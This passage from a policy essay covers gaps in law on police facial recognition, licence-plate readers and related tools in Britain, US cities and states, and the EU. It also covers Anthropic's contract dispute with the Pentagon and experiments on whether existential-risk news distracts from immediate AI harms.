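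In 2022, researchers at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre audited three British police deployments against legal and ethical standards they had compiled themselves. All three fell short. London has since rewritten its policy, so the audit is better evidence of how police behaved after Bridges than of how they behave now.

The government accepts that the present law is a "patchwork". In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, it promised a specific law, independent bias tests and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology. Officers could use face matching only when they believed wanted people "could be present" in an area. Wanted people could nearly always be present in central London, so the protection will depend on how the law defines proportionate use.

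The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plan on 17 November, when no bill had yet reached Parliament. The commissioner, William Webster, also asked how the watchdog would work, whether it would have enough money, and who would judge whether a technology was acceptable. He had seen practice differ between police forces. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to "similar technologies" and to other public bodies, but a handwritten list of suspects may be too simple to count as a similar technology. Scotland's government intends to settle whether live face matching is lawful before police there begin to use it (Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026)).

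### American ordinances and state laws

The United States has no federal statute on police use of face matching. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes many law enforcement uses. But it allows waivers, excludes national security systems and does not bind city police.

More than 20 cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances. These typically require the police to describe a technology in public and get the council's approval before buying it, then report each year on how they used it. The ordinances work well for simple systems because they usually cover gunshot detectors and plate readers as well as face matching.

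Compliance with city bans on police face matching has been patchy, and a ban does little if officers can get another force to run the search. San Francisco banned its police from using face matching in 2019, and Austin followed in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had since asked outside agencies for at least five searches, and that Austin officers had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These numbers are small, but they come only from the records that journalists managed to obtain.

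In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance let police use face matching only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required them to report each use to the council. A year later, officers began receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The Washington Post found in May 2025 that these alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, including some for non-violent offences, and that none appeared in the reports to the council. The police chief had suspended the alerts that April.

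Police can obey a disclosure law without telling the public much. New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The city's Department of Investigation reported in 2022 that the police had largely complied with the act's wording, but had grouped different technologies together and described them in very general terms.

By the end of 2024, 15 states had laws limiting police face matching, according to a count in Tech Policy Press. Maryland's 2024 law restricts it to listed crimes and forbids officers to arrest someone on the basis of a match alone. Virginia requires police to use software that, in a NIST test, found at least 98% of the people it should have found, with little variation between demographic groups. Unlike a frontier threshold, this one excludes software for being too weak. But a program could find 98% of the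 people in a database and still produce many false matches for people who are not in it.

Virginia also passed a law on licence-plate readers in 2025. Police must delete most records after 21 days. Before they stop a car because of an alert, they must have independent grounds or confirm that the plate matches the database. Confirming the plate would have caught the misread in Sherwood, Arkansas, but not the 161 mistaken alerts in Los Angeles, which came from an out-of-date list.

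### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon

Companies that make frontier models can forbid uses that no law forbids. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion.

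In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's model Claude in Defense Department systems created a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

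A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

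There is a reasonable case for the department's principle, if not for its methods, because an elected government answers to voters for how it uses weapons and a software company does not. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and no American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. If the ruling stands, other suppliers have good reason not to insist on their own limits.

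Even if Anthropic wins, its terms will bind only its customers. The makers of simple systems could write similar terms, but a firm that sells mainly to police forces has little reason to forbid police uses. Amazon stopped selling its face-matching software to US police in 2020, but police could buy from many other companies. Such terms are also harder to enforce for some products. Anthropic can cut off a customer that breaks its terms because much of its business consists of running the model for other people, while a manufacturer cannot switch off a mine it has sold.

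### Whether frontier risks crowd out present harms

Frontier rules would be partly to blame for the gaps in other law if those gaps persist because politicians are preoccupied with catastrophes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Three online experiments in 2024 tested how news about AI affects people's views of its risks. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had another 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed more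 in content than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how large their impact would be.

As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. Its last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

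| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study fits the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

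It is much weaker evidence about governments. The participants were paid volunteers who answered questions after one set of headlines, and they could rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. A legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose, as does a foundation with a fixed budget. Years of lobbying might also have different effects from five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

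*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim that talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms into two steps. The talk would have to cause the hype and investment that critics complain of, and the hype and investment would then have to draw attention from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may instead have caused both the investment and the fear of existential risk.

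It is unclear whether the EU's attention to frontier models has delayed its rules on simpler systems. The Commission can now inspect frontier models, while duties on police use of AI don't apply until 2027. But legislators gave other reasons for that delay, and the law that postponed the police duties also banned nudification apps. The work is also done mostly by different staff, since the Commission supervises models and national authorities supervise police. A proper test would compare budgets, staff and legislative time before and after governments took up frontier risk, and nobody appears to have done one.

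### Gaps by use and place

Other rules catch some of what thresholds leave out, especially where data protection regulators are active, so critics usually overstate the gap. The remaining gaps are specific, and several result from exemptions in, or weak enforcement of, laws that otherwise cover the systems involved.

| Use | Place | Rule that fails to reach it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking suspects with a hand-written points formula | EU | AI Act: the formula does not infer anything, though data protection law may apply |
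| Sending officers to gunshot alerts | EU | AI Act's high-risk list: it mostly concerns assessments of people |
| Predicting where crime will happen | EU | AI Act's ban on crime prediction: it covers people, not places |
| Searching stored photographs for a suspect | EU | AI Act's police duties: they begin in December 2027, with an exception for first identifications |
| Surveillance for national security | EU | AI Act: excluded |
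| Live face matching | England and Wales | Planned statute: not yet before Parliament |
| Face matching through another police force | US cities with bans | Local ordinances: they do not bind the other force |
| Stops based on outdated plate lists | Virginia | Plate-reader law: officers can satisfy it by checking the plate against the same list |
| Coercive use of another company's software | Anywhere | Anthropic's terms: they bind only its customers |
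| Strikes on people from a ranked list | Armed conflicts | Proposed rules on autonomous weapons: an officer approves each target |
| Laying anti-personnel mines | Countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty | The treaty: it binds only its members |
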